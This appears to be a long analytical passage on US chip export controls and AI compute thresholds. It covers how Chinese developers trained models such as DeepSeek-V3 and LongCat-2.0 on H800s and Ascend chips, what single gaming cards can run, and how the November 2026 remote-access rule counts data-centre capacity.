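DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, trained V3 on 2,048 H800s in less than two months. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the run at 2.788 million GPU-hours, or $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour. That excludes earlier research and test runs. Buying the chips at $30,000 each would have cost about $61 million. V3 scored 88.5% on MMLU and performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading American models at the time.

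*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares DeepSeek's training run with that of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which needed 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100s for similar or worse results. Meta used 11 times as many GPU-hours, but its run also needed about 11.5 times as much computation, because Llama uses all 405 billion parameters for every token. Both companies' chips therefore did about the same useful work per hour, roughly 35% of their 16-bit peak, and DeepSeek saved money mainly because its model needed less computation.

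*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses standard formulas to estimate that training a model like V3 takes about 2.5 million GPU-hours. This is compatible with the reported figure, which is plausible without a hidden breakthrough.

The slower links did create extra engineering work for DeepSeek. It wrote software that sends data while the chips keep calculating, and it did much of the arithmetic in 8 bits, where an H800 is twice as fast. But V3 is weak evidence about combining many slow chips, since its chips were not slow and there were only 2,048 of them. It is better evidence that the 2022 limit on links was too mild to matter much. Other Chinese developers also used the H800. According to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), ERNIE 4.5 used 2,016 of them, and MiniMax spent about $530,000 on three weeks of reinforcement learning with 512.

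### Hunyuan-Large: slower arithmetic

The H20 has the opposite weakness. Its TPP is about 2,370, or 15% of the H100's, but it has more memory than a standard H100 and equally fast NVLink. The run in the table would take about 5,700 H20s or about 850 H200s, running for 100 days at 30% utilisation. Tencent's case is therefore closer to real aggregation than DeepSeek's.

*Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) presents Tencent's model as evidence that hardware-based export controls are futile. It puts the H20 at three-quarters of the H100's performance, which greatly overstates the H20's arithmetic speed and so understates how many chips Tencent had to combine.

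The claim that Tencent used H20s rests on the company's own statement. Tencent's published code shows that the training ran on NVIDIA data-centre GPUs, eight to a server, with fast network links between servers. But readers can't tell from it whether the GPUs were H20s or H100s, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge. Tencent researchers had also used A100s and H100s, both restricted, for other models. The statement may still be true, and a company with several thousand H20s could easily have done a run of this size.

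### Models trained on Ascend chips

Until mid-2026, Chinese developers used domestic chips mostly for inference. Shen (2026), in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?*, wrote on 17 June that none of China's top models were known to have been pre-trained on them. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Post-training, which then teaches the model to follow instructions and reason, takes much less computation. It used 5,000 of DeepSeek-V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours.

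Post-training moved to Huawei's chips first. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, reports that, according to the Shenzhen government, the largest version of DeepSeek-V4 was post-trained on a cluster of about 1,000 Ascend 910Cs.

At the end of June, the food-delivery company Meituan released LongCat-2.0 and said it had used Chinese hardware for both pre-training and inference. Meituan did not name the supplier, but Shen (2026) notes in *Meituan debuts China’s biggest AI model trained on local chips* that it used Huawei's software for communication between chips. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model of the same size, had used Chinese chips only for inference.

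LongCat-2.0 is the best available test of quantity against quality. 杨 (2026), in *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布*, gives a cluster of 50,000 chips that processed more than a trillion tokens a day once it ran steadily. That allows an estimate of the speed each chip achieved:

6 × 48 billion × 1 trillion tokens ÷ 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP/s

3.3 × 10^18 ÷ 50,000 chips ≈ 67 trillion FLOP/s per chip

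DeepSeek's H800s averaged about 340 trillion, five times as much as Meituan's chips. Meituan used 24 times as many chips as DeepSeek and got about five times the total speed. This estimate assumes that the whole cluster worked on this one run. If so, 35 trillion tokens took about 42 million chip-hours, but *LongCat-2.0*, the developer's description of the model, mentions only "millions of accelerator-hours". If the run used fewer chips, the average speed per chip was higher than estimated.

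Meituan put much of its effort into keeping the cluster running. Automatic recovery and other measures cut the cluster's daily failure rate by more than 70%, and better scheduling raised the chips' utilisation by half. In Meituan's own comparison, the model scored 59.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering on real code, against 58.6 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

China Telecom's *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) explains that the Ascend 910C chips used for training are strong at multiplying tables of numbers but weaker at other operations and at reading memory. The designers therefore gave the model 45 wide layers instead of 60 narrower ones, so that table multiplication made up more of the work. That change alone made training about 10% faster.

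They also dropped pipeline parallelism, which in their example would have left chips idle 27% of the time. Together with other software changes, this cut the time per step from 36.4 to 24.5 seconds in a test on 1,024 processors. Keeping the servers' background programs away from the processor cores that served the training run raised speed by 1–2% on 512 chips and by 5–10% on 8,192. The gain was greater on the larger cluster because one late server delays more of the others. These results don't show how good the 285-billion-parameter model is.

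Moving from GPUs to Ascend chips takes extra work. Developers of *Intern Lumina U2* (2026), an image and language model trained entirely on these chips, had to rebuild parts of their software because the GPU versions would not run. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026), a field study, found that the Ascend version of a popular program for running models only partly matched the features of the NVIDIA version.

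DeepSeek has been narrowing this difference. On 1 December 2026 it released the software it uses to run its models on Ascend (Chu, *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*, 2026). It also reportedly plans to train its next model, V5, on the same chips (TechNode, *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026).

### The CloudMatrix 384 and its successors

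Huawei compensates for slower chips by connecting far more of them with fast links. NVIDIA joins 72 Blackwell GPUs into one fast network, while Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910Cs in 48 servers. According to *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025), every processor can reach every other one over this network, at several times the bandwidth of the ordinary network between CloudMatrix systems.

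| | CloudMatrix 384 | NVIDIA rack with 72 Blackwell GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Peak 16-bit speed per chip | About 0.75 petaflops | 2.5 petaflops |
| Peak 16-bit speed in total | About 290 petaflops | 180 petaflops |
| Memory on the chips | 49 TB | 13 TB |
| Power | About 560 kW | About 140 kW |
| Power per trillion operations per second | 1.9 watts | 0.8 watts |

Huawei's machine uses five times as many chips to reach 1.6 times the speed and almost four times the memory. It draws four times the power, or about two and a half times as much for the same amount of computation. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that the machine draws 560 kW. At eight cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra 420 kW would cost about $290,000 a year, which the owner of such a machine could afford if the local grid has spare capacity.

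*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives a formula for how fast the links between chips must be. When a token visits one of the model's experts, the chips do 6 × h × d operations and send 3 × h bytes, where h is the width of the layer and d is the width of the expert. That is 2 × d operations per byte, or 6,144 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. One gigabyte per second of bandwidth is therefore enough for about 6.1 trillion operations per second, and faster links bring no further gain. By this rule, an Ascend 910C needs about 120 GB per second, and Huawei's network provides several hundred. A home upload line of 60 Mbit/s could support only 46 billion operations per second, about 1/7,000 of the peak speed of one RTX 4090.

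China Telecom's software matches communication between chips to the layout of the hardware. Chips within a SuperPod constantly exchange pieces of the model, while only gradients travel between SuperPods. The training run used 8,192 chips, the equivalent of more than 21 SuperPods.

In September 2025, Huawei announced plans to connect more chips in one fast network. The Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due in late 2026, would have 8,192 new Ascend 950 chips, and a successor due in 2027 would have 15,488. Based on its announced speed, each Ascend 950 would have a TPP of about 8,000, less than the 910C's 12,000. The Atlas 950 would still have about 14 times the total TPP of a CloudMatrix 384 because it would have 21 times as many chips.

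Huawei aggregated these chips inside one expensive machine that fills a row of racks and draws as much power as hundreds of homes, not across scattered commodity hardware. The 910C isn't a commodity chip either. Its TPP is two and a half times the US threshold, so an American company would need a licence to sell an equivalent chip to China. Huawei has shown that a state-backed industry can build its own restricted-class chips and link them well, but this is little evidence that someone could get similar capability from a warehouse of gaming cards.

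### Limits on chips and memory

The supply of Ascend chips limits how far Huawei can take this approach. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) cites an estimate that the January 2026 licensing policy would let Chinese buyers purchase just under a million H200s. That is more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make that year, which implies fewer than 500,000 domestic chips. The paper also reports that Beijing has limited purchases of foreign chips, in some cases by requiring companies to buy Chinese chips as well.

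Memory is another constraint. The fast memory beside an AI processor comes mainly from South Korean and American companies, and the US restricted its sale to China in December 2024. In 2025 the Canadian firm TechInsights opened several 910Cs and found processors made by Taiwan's TSMC and memory made by South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix. So at least some of Huawei's chips have depended on foreign parts. Huawei says the Ascend 950 uses memory designed by Huawei, which would ease the problem if the company can make enough of it.

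### What else the developers had

A Chinese company that owns weak chips may also have used stronger ones to build a good model. Chinese companies bought A100s and H800s before the rules changed, and these chips remain useful for years. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Companies have also rented restricted chips in other countries, which the US rule of November 2026 is meant to limit. This concern applies less to LongCat-2.0 than to the other models, because Meituan says the whole training run used domestic hardware, but the earlier research could have used other chips.

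Distillation is harder to account for. A developer sends many questions to a strong model, collects the answers and trains a weaker model on them. The weaker model gains some of the stronger one's abilities without repeating the computation that produced them. The method is common and takes relatively little compute. For example, DeepSeek distilled its own reasoning model, R1, into V3.

In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing models. Reuters quotes an unnamed US official as saying that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have caught up (*China taps US AI models to train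 home-grown rivals*, 2026). Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. In July talks, Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique.

Nobody outside the companies can say how much distillation contributed. It barely affects the computation figures above, because answers from another model make up a small part of the training text. If the US official is right, Chinese results are less useful as evidence about weak chips, since the models' ability came partly from the powerful clusters that trained the American models. A company that relies on distillation also needs a stronger model to learn from, so it can follow the leaders closely but will struggle to overtake them.

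### How far behind are Chinese models?

Chinese models trail American ones by a matter of months on tests. DeepSeek wrote in its V4 report that its best model fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in reasoning, which suggested a lag of three to six months. On longer tasks, it said the model roughly matched the leading open-weight models but not the best closed ones. Those comparisons date from the first half of 2026, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released stronger models since. American companies also have better models that they have not released, so a lag measured against public models is a minimum.

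The gap in training computation is much wider. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and LongCat-2.0 each took about 10^25 FLOP, close to the EU's threshold. Extrapolating Epoch AI's trend gives about 3 × 10^27 FLOP for the largest runs of late 2026, about 300 times more. At fivefold growth a year, that is a lag of about three and a half years. The true ratio could be much smaller or larger, because the frontier figure is a projection and neither count includes all post-training.

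If smuggled chips equal to 660,000 H100s made up a third of China's stock, the country had about two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 13% of the world's total. Chinese developers have lagged much less in ability than in computing power, thanks to some mixture of better methods, distillation and concentration on a few models.

### Did the controls fail?

Gupta and colleagues, who are critical of the controls, argue that better software keeps making older and weaker chips more useful, so any threshold will become less effective. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) predicts that controls on hardware alone will largely fail to slow China, because progress depends less and less on raw computing power, though it concedes that the controls do limit the computing power Chinese companies have. DeepSeek-V3 supports the critics on one point, since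 it matched top models despite a rule that was supposed to deny them to China. But efficient methods are published, so they also help companies with more chips.

People who build the models tend to describe the controls as a burden. DeepSeek's chief executive said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026), an article in a state-run newspaper, reports that in December 2026 MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, gave the company's new M4 model 50 points out of 100 and named limited computing power as the biggest constraint. Executives have reasons to blame a shortage for a disappointing model, but both statements fit the figures. The first known Chinese model of this size pre-trained on domestic chips arrived almost four years after the controls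 began, and its chips seem to have run at a fifth of the H800's useful speed.

Estimating how much the controls slowed China would require knowing what Chinese companies would have built with unlimited access to NVIDIA's chips, and how much of their progress came from restricted chips and distillation. The evidence suggests that the controls made these companies spend more money and use more power and engineering time, but it isn't enough to estimate the delay in months.

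Whether the controls worked also depends on their aim. Tang and Tran point out that the US has never settled whether it wants to cap Chinese capability, slow its growth or shape the conditions under which it develops. The controls have clearly failed to cap capability at the level of 2024's leading models, but they may have slowed its growth to some degree. If the aim was to keep Chinese companies dependent on American chips, the controls probably worked against it, because they gave Huawei customers who would otherwise have bought from NVIDIA. Since January 2026 the US has allowed some H200 sales, partly in the hope of winning those customers back, but Tang and Tran see no sign that this has changed China's drive to replace American technology.

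## Which AI capabilities need no large cluster?

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 data-centre GPUs, but it published the finished parameters, so anyone who downloads them doesn't have to repeat the training. Training, adapting and running a model make very different demands on hardware, so a limit on clusters or training runs can restrict one of these jobs and hardly affect the others.

### Training, adapting and running a model

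The table compares the three jobs for a model with 27 billion parameters, roughly the largest that fits on a 24 GB gaming card. The pre-training figures are based on an assumed 400 tokens of text per parameter. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that recent open-weight models use 20 times the older rule of about 20 tokens per parameter. For the two kinds of training, the cards run at 30% utilisation.

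| Job | Computation | Work for RTX 4090s | Exchange between cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 10.8 trillion tokens | 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 2,000 cards for 100 days | Constant |
| Adapting on 100 million tokens | 1.6 × 10^19 FLOP | One card for two days | Little or none |
| Writing a 1,000-token answer | 5 × 10^13 FLOP | One card for about half a minute | None |

Adapting the model takes about 100,000 times less computation than pre-training it, so a few weak machines can do it in reasonable time. Memory is the harder constraint. Updating all 27 billion parameters would take about 216 GB of memory, or nine such cards. A developer with one card can instead keep the original parameters fixed and train a small set of additional ones, which is called parameter-efficient fine-tuning.

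Running a model divides most easily, since a thousand cards in a thousand places can serve a thousand users without exchanging any data.

### How soon frontier performance reaches a single card

In August 2025, Epoch AI measured how long models that run on one gaming card take to match the best models anywhere. It took the strongest open-weight models that fit on the top gaming card of the time, up to 28 billion parameters for the RTX 4090 and 40 billion for the RTX 5090. It fitted one trend line to their scores and another to those of the best models, then measured the average time lag between the two lines.

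| Measure | What it tests | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Very hard multiple-choice science questions | 7.4 months |
| MMLU-Pro | A harder version of the MMLU exam | 7.3 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A combination of several tests | 6.3 months |
| LM Arena | Users' votes between two models' answers | 12.4 months |

OpenAI's o1 scored 75% on GPQA-Diamond in December 2024. EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-parameter model from the South Korean company LG, scored 74% in July 2025.

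The first three results are not independent, since the combined index includes the other two tests. Epoch AI warns that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be somewhat longer. The LM Arena result, which is based on user preferences, also suggests a longer lag. However, single-card models were catching up on that measure, improving by about 125 points a year compared with 80 for frontier models.

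Epoch AI's list contains no newer measurement for single cards. Its 2026 figures cover open-weight models of any size. In May, it found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January, compared with about three months in October 2025. In October 2026, it put the lag in hacking ability at six to seven months. Many of the strongest open-weight models are far too large for a gaming card, so the lag for single cards is probably longer than four months.

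### What one card could run in 2026

The blog Intelligibberish (May 2026) ranked models that run on an RTX 4090. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real bugs in software projects, and AIME is an American mathematics competition for school students.

| Model | Parameters (in use per token) | Reported score | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 27B (Alibaba) | 27 billion (all) | 77.2% on SWE-bench Verified | 30–40 |
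| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B (Alibaba) | 35 billion (3 billion) | 73.4% on SWE-bench Verified | 100–120 |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | 31 billion (all) | 89.2% on AIME | About 30 |

A blog's ranking is weak evidence for exact scores, but the speeds are plausible. The card reads 1,008 GB per second from its memory and must read the whole 27-billion-parameter model, about 15 GB when compressed, for each token, so it could generate at most 69 tokens per second. The mixture-of-experts model is faster because the card reads only a fraction of that model's parameters for each token. These models came out in the first half of the year, so the best single-card models in December 2026 are probably better.

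Long tasks strain the card more than short ones. Besides the parameters, it has to store intermediate results for every earlier token in the conversation. Epoch AI's limit of about 27 billion parameters on an RTX 4090 assumes a conversation of 8,000 tokens:

27 billion × 0.54 bytes + 7.1 GB for the conversation + 2.1 GB for software ≈ 24 GB

Models that reason at length can write 20,000 tokens for one answer, which Epoch AI estimates would take about 16 GB of memory. That would leave room for a model with only about 11 billion parameters on the RTX 4090 and 25 billion on the RTX 5090. The two Qwen models can in principle handle conversations of more than 262,000 tokens, but a gaming card is unlikely to have enough memory for that.

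In the talk *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) forecast that a model running on a single RTX 5090 would match GLM 5.2, one of the largest open-weight models of the time, in roughly 18 months. That is longer than any of Epoch AI's lags, although GLM 5.2 was itself behind the frontier.

### Why small models have improved

The simplest way to fit a larger model on a card is to store its parameters at lower numerical precision, which is called quantisation. Developers usually train and release parameters as 16-bit numbers, but a user can round them to 4 bits, which distinguish 16 levels. If a group of parameters shares a step size of 0.1, for instance, a value of 0.37 is stored as 4 steps, or 0.4. The file also has to include the step sizes, so a parameter takes about 0.54 bytes on average instead of two. A model with 27 billion parameters shrinks from 54 GB to about 15 GB and loses some accuracy.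 Rounding to even fewer bits would fit larger models on the card, but output quality would fall noticeably.

Small models have also become better for their size. Epoch AI lists the June 2023 version of GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters, though OpenAI has never confirmed that number. A year later Google released Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters, about 1.5% as many, and it scored slightly higher on both GPQA-Diamond (36% against 31%) and LM Arena.

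Part of the improvement comes from distillation. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters scored 47% on GPQA-Diamond. DeepSeek trained a model of the same family and size on answers from its own much larger R1, and that model scored 62%.

Much of the rest comes from more training. In the table's example, pre-training the 27-billion-parameter model takes 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, more than three times as much as Covenant-72B, the largest training run completed over the internet. Someone who runs the model on a gaming card benefits from that computation without having to assemble it. This is repurposing, and it is no evidence that gaming cards could have trained the model.

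Better methods also reduce the computation needed for training. Epoch AI estimates that the training computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^25 FLOP today would need 1.7 × 10^24 in a year and 2.8 × 10^23 in two years, less than Covenant-72B used. But the estimate comes from frontier models, whose developers have the best methods and data, and a network of volunteers may not improve as quickly.

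Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, suggests that growth at the frontier could reduce the computation everyone else needs, if the largest models help researchers find more efficient methods. Kembery also cautions that progress in small models could plateau.

Models have also become cheaper to run. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of five to ten per year, because of better hardware, better algorithms and economic forces.

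### Reinforcement learning on scattered machines

Reinforcement learning, which many developers use after pre-training, is also easy to divide among machines, because most of the work is generating attempts at problems, which each machine can do independently.

The best-known test is INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect's run with more than 800 machines. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, describe how it adapted QwQ-32B, Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter model:

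1. Prime Intellect's own cluster sent the latest version of the model to the contributors.
2. Their machines wrote 16 attempts at each of 256 problems, which came from a collection of 285,000 mathematics and programming tasks.
3. Each attempt scored 1 if it was correct and 0 if it was not, with a smaller adjustment for length.
4. Trusted computers checked samples of the work.
5. The central cluster compared the attempts at each problem and updated the model, while contributors were already working on the next batch.

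Sending out the model took 14 minutes on average because its parameters filled 62 GB. Meanwhile, the contributors kept generating attempts with an older version. In a test with a much smaller model, training went equally well when the attempts came from a version up to four steps old. The contributors had to send back very little data. If each attempt were 10,000 tokens long, at four bytes per token, all 4,096 attempts for a step would total about 160 MB across all contributors. By comparison, data parallelism would require every copy of the model to send a gradient of about 64 GB.

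Generating attempts took four times as much computation as training on them, partly because the system discarded any group of 16 attempts at a problem that all succeeded or all failed, and then generated more. The method learns from differences between attempts, so the model learns nothing from such groups. Epoch AI adds that memory speed limits text generation, so it takes more GPU time than its operation count suggests. Jaghouar and colleagues expect generation's share of the computation to rise further as problems get harder and successful attempts rarer.

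Outsiders could have cheated by choosing easy problems or running a smaller model, so a fixed rule assigned the problems, and the checking software could detect a different or compressed model. Checking an answer was up to 100 times faster than writing it.

These checks also kept out the weakest machines. A 4-bit version of the model would have fit on an RTX 5090, but contributors had to run the model at 16 bits, which takes at least three 24 GB cards. Jaghouar and colleagues say that consumer-grade GPUs can do this work, though some contributors used full servers of H100s. The company did all the training on its own cluster.

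### Did INTELLECT-2 get better?

Jaghouar and colleagues report that INTELLECT-2 beat QwQ-32B on four of five tests. It scored 78.8% against 76.6% on the 2024 AIME problems and 67.8% against 66.1% on a programming test, but 81.5% against 83.4% on following instructions. Prime Intellect acknowledges in *INTELLECT-2 Release* (2025) that large general gains over QwQ-32B were hard to get, because Alibaba had already trained it with a lot of reinforcement learning.

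Outside researchers Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) doubted even the small gain, writing in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that INTELLECT-2 "seems to underperform relative to its base model". They cite *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, in which Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) retested many models under uniform conditions. That paper first appeared a month before INTELLECT-2, so the comparison presumably comes from a later version or from the paper's public leaderboard.

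The 2024 AIME set has only 30 problems, so one extra correct answer raises the score by 3.3 points, more than the gain that Jaghouar and colleagues report. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that scores on such tests vary by 5 to 15 points between identical runs with different random seeds, and they recommend averaging at least ten runs. They also found that reinforcement learning brought little or no significant gain to most of the small distilled models they tested, all trained in the ordinary way. Kryś and colleagues therefore leave open whether scattered machines were to blame. INTELLECT-2 is good evidence that strangers' machines can generate the attempts but very weak evidence that the process produced a better model.

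In December 2025, Epoch AI still listed INTELLECT-2 as the largest run of this kind, and Prime Intellect had used a central cluster for its successor. *Sharing is Caring* (2025), from the company Gensyn, describes a method with no central cluster, in which each machine trains its own model and learns partly from attempts that other machines share. The total reward during training rose by up to 94% in controlled experiments, but this is weak evidence of how the method would work with a large model and unreliable participants. *AuroraRL* (2026) proposes another system for reinforcement learning over a decentralised network.

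### Strong models and many copies

The strongest open-weight models need many gaming cards. At 0.54 bytes per parameter, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters take up 864 GB, which fills 36 RTX 4090s before counting the memory needed for a conversation. Running the model as a pipeline across these cards needs little bandwidth. At GPT-3's width, one token's activations come to about 25 kilobytes, which a home connection uploads in 3 milliseconds. Delay is the larger problem. If the 36 cards were in different homes, with a 50-millisecond delay between each card and the next, each token would take almost two seconds. In a single room, the network delay would be negligible.

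The newsletter *The Hardware Stood Still* describes enthusiasts who already link several ordinary computers because the largest consumer machines have only 128 GB of memory. Linked computers are enough for private use, and a small company could do more with a few rented servers.

Serving many users or running many agents takes many chips even if each copy of the model is small. A model with 27 billion parameters and one conversation fill an RTX 4090, so 10,000 agents using it at once would need 10,000 cards. The cards would draw up to 4.5 megawatts and cost about $16 million at their launch price. Training a model with 10^25 FLOP in 100 days would take only slightly more cards, although the agents' cards would not need fast links between them. Smaller models would allow several agents per card but would do worse work.

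Data-centre hardware is also improving faster at running AI agents than its arithmetic speed suggests. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its total 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6-fold. The agent figure also reflects memory and the links between chips, the main weaknesses of gaming cards.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) also reports that token use appears to be rising much faster than the capacity to produce tokens. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, which covers both training and running models. Kryś and colleagues argue that publishing a model's parameters does not spread its capabilities on a large scale, because most people cannot afford the specialised clusters needed to run many copies.

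### What a training threshold does not guard

A threshold for training runs takes effect while a developer is building a model. The EU's duties may affect how carefully the developer tests the model or whether it releases the parameters, but copies that people have already downloaded can't be recalled. Adapting the 27-billion-parameter model in the earlier example takes less than two millionths of the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

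Restrictions on training therefore no longer prevent people from getting capabilities that public models already have. A public model running on a single gaming card can fix many software bugs and answer hard questions in science and mathematics. Smaller networks can recognise objects from a drone, as the AI modules in Russian weapons suggest. Models that run on a few servers can do more. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that the open-weight models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's models a commercial success.

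Hacking is the clearest security concern. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3 had turned security fixes from six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release. An attacker who can pay that much does not need to train a model or own a cluster.

Closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private, remain ahead of downloadable ones, and their developers can refuse or monitor users. In hacking, the lead is six to seven months by Epoch AI's figures. If developers keep publishing strong models at the current pace, defenders will have about that long to prepare for each new ability before it appears in a model anyone can download.

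## Which thresholds can be split up, and which count the total?

A buyer who replaces one restricted chip with ten ordinary ones stays below a limit on single chips. The swap makes no difference under a limit on training runs, because the ten chips' operations add up to the same total. The effect of a limit on clusters depends on which chips the law treats as one cluster.

### Limits on single chips

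The US threshold of 4,800 TPP applies to each chip separately, so a buyer may own ten thousand chips just below it as freely as one. The performance-density criterion also covers some small data-centre chips below that threshold, but not gaming cards.

US officials have also tried to limit quantities. The January 2026 policy caps exports of H200-class chips to China at half of American sales, but does not count chips that need no licence. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 went further and gave many countries an allocation of total TPP. According to BIS, all the TPP it approved under a licence would count against the host country's allocation, while companies with a special authorisation would get their own. The rule counted chips the same way whether they were in one building or fifty. The government never enforced it, and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

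### Limits on training runs

The European and Californian thresholds count all the operations in a training run, wherever the chips are. Spreading a run across many sites can even bring it above a threshold, because it can increase the total computation. Epoch AI roughly estimates that training across 10,000 groups takes six times the computation, so a model that needs 2 × 10^24 FLOP in one data centre would need 1.2 × 10^25 across 10,000 homes, which is above the EU's threshold.

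Regulators depend on developers to report how much computation they used. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU's law, a 2023 US executive order and Britain's voluntary scheme all rely on such reports, with no independent technical way to check them. Self-reporting may be tolerable for a large company whose staff and suppliers could contradict a false report, but it is a poor check on someone who wants to go unnoticed.

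The American order, which the Trump administration revoked in January 2025, also made cloud companies report clusters that exceeded both 10^20 operations per second and 100 Gbit/s of networking. About 100,000 H100s at peak speed would reach 10^20 operations per second. A cluster with slower links did not have to be reported, however many chips it had.

A per-run count also leaves out computation before or after the run. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how governments could regulate models in use, lists four examples from earlier work by Pistillo and Villalobos. Developers can adapt a smaller finished model, reuse parts of existing models, enlarge a model after training, or let it compute for longer when it answers (inference). California's count covers some of this computation because it includes later fine-tuning. But none of the training thresholds that *Beyond Training* compares attaches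 any duty to inference.

### The rule of November 2026

The newest American limit counts the total computing power that a data centre supplies to certain customers. BIS set it in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November and is open for public comment until 19 January 2027.

Until then, a Chinese company could legally rent chips abroad that it could not import. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS concluded in January 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to export rules, and reaffirmed this in 2014. The new rule narrows that position.

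Exporters now need a licence when they know that advanced chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a covered company access to a "significant volume" of computing power. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A Chinese group's European subsidiary is therefore covered. Officials decide on applications case by case.

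The owner or operator of a data centre also needs a licence if the data centre starts to supply a covered company on this scale after the sale. Owners and operators whose data centres did so before 19 November have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster adds that building an American chip into a foreign-made server doesn't exempt the chip. Recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies, are exempt because BIS does not consider them a comparable security threat.

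"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. An H200 has a TPP of 15,832, and dividing TPP by 16 gives the speed in trillions of 16-bit operations per second:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H200s

12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion FLOP/s, or 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP/s

7.5 × 10^17 × 0.3 utilisation × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days

A Chinese customer could therefore stay under the limit and still train a model about the size of Tencent's Hunyuan-Large, using four times the computation of Covenant-72B. Within the limit, a run of DeepSeek-V3's size would take about 170 days, and reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would take 17 months. DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800s had a total TPP of about 32 million, nearly three times the limit. The limit is far below the frontier, but it allows customers to train models like those that were among the best at the end of 2024.

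The rule limits capacity rather than training, so it also covers inference. The 758 H200s would have 107 terabytes of memory, enough for about 120 copies of DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 4 bits per parameter, not counting the memory needed for conversations. BIS cites both training and running advanced models as reasons for the rule.

The total depends on whether customers are counted separately or together. In one place BIS refers to access for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster describes access for "companies". If ten unrelated Chinese startups each rent 100 H200s in the same data centre, they have 15.8 million TPP together but only 1.6 million each. Counting them together would bring many small, unrelated customers into scope, while counting them separately would let a large data centre serve many Chinese tenants.

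### When are data centres "linked"?

The 12 million TPP can be in one data centre or spread across "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as sites whose networks let them pool resources, share work and keep copies of the same data, so that they operate as one. A digital connection is enough to link them. The 2022 definition of a supercomputer is much narrower, covering only a single room.

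A cloud company's neighbouring sites with fast fibre between them are clearly linked. Sites that use low-communication training are harder to classify. Covenant-72B's servers worked alone for 20 minutes at a time, then exchanged updates for about 70 seconds. After each exchange, every site held the same parameters, which looks like keeping copies of the same data. But no work moved between sites during a round, so a company could argue that the sites did not spread work among themselves and that the definition requires all three functions. BIS wrote the rule to stop companies from getting around chip controls remotely, which favours reading the definition broadly. Morrison Foerster considers the method of aggregation one of the main issues for industry to comment on.

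Split ownership is a bigger difficulty because the licence requirement depends on knowledge. One operator with several sites knows what they do together. But if several operators each rent capacity to the same customer, only the customer's software connects the sites, and the operators and chip exporters may not know about it.

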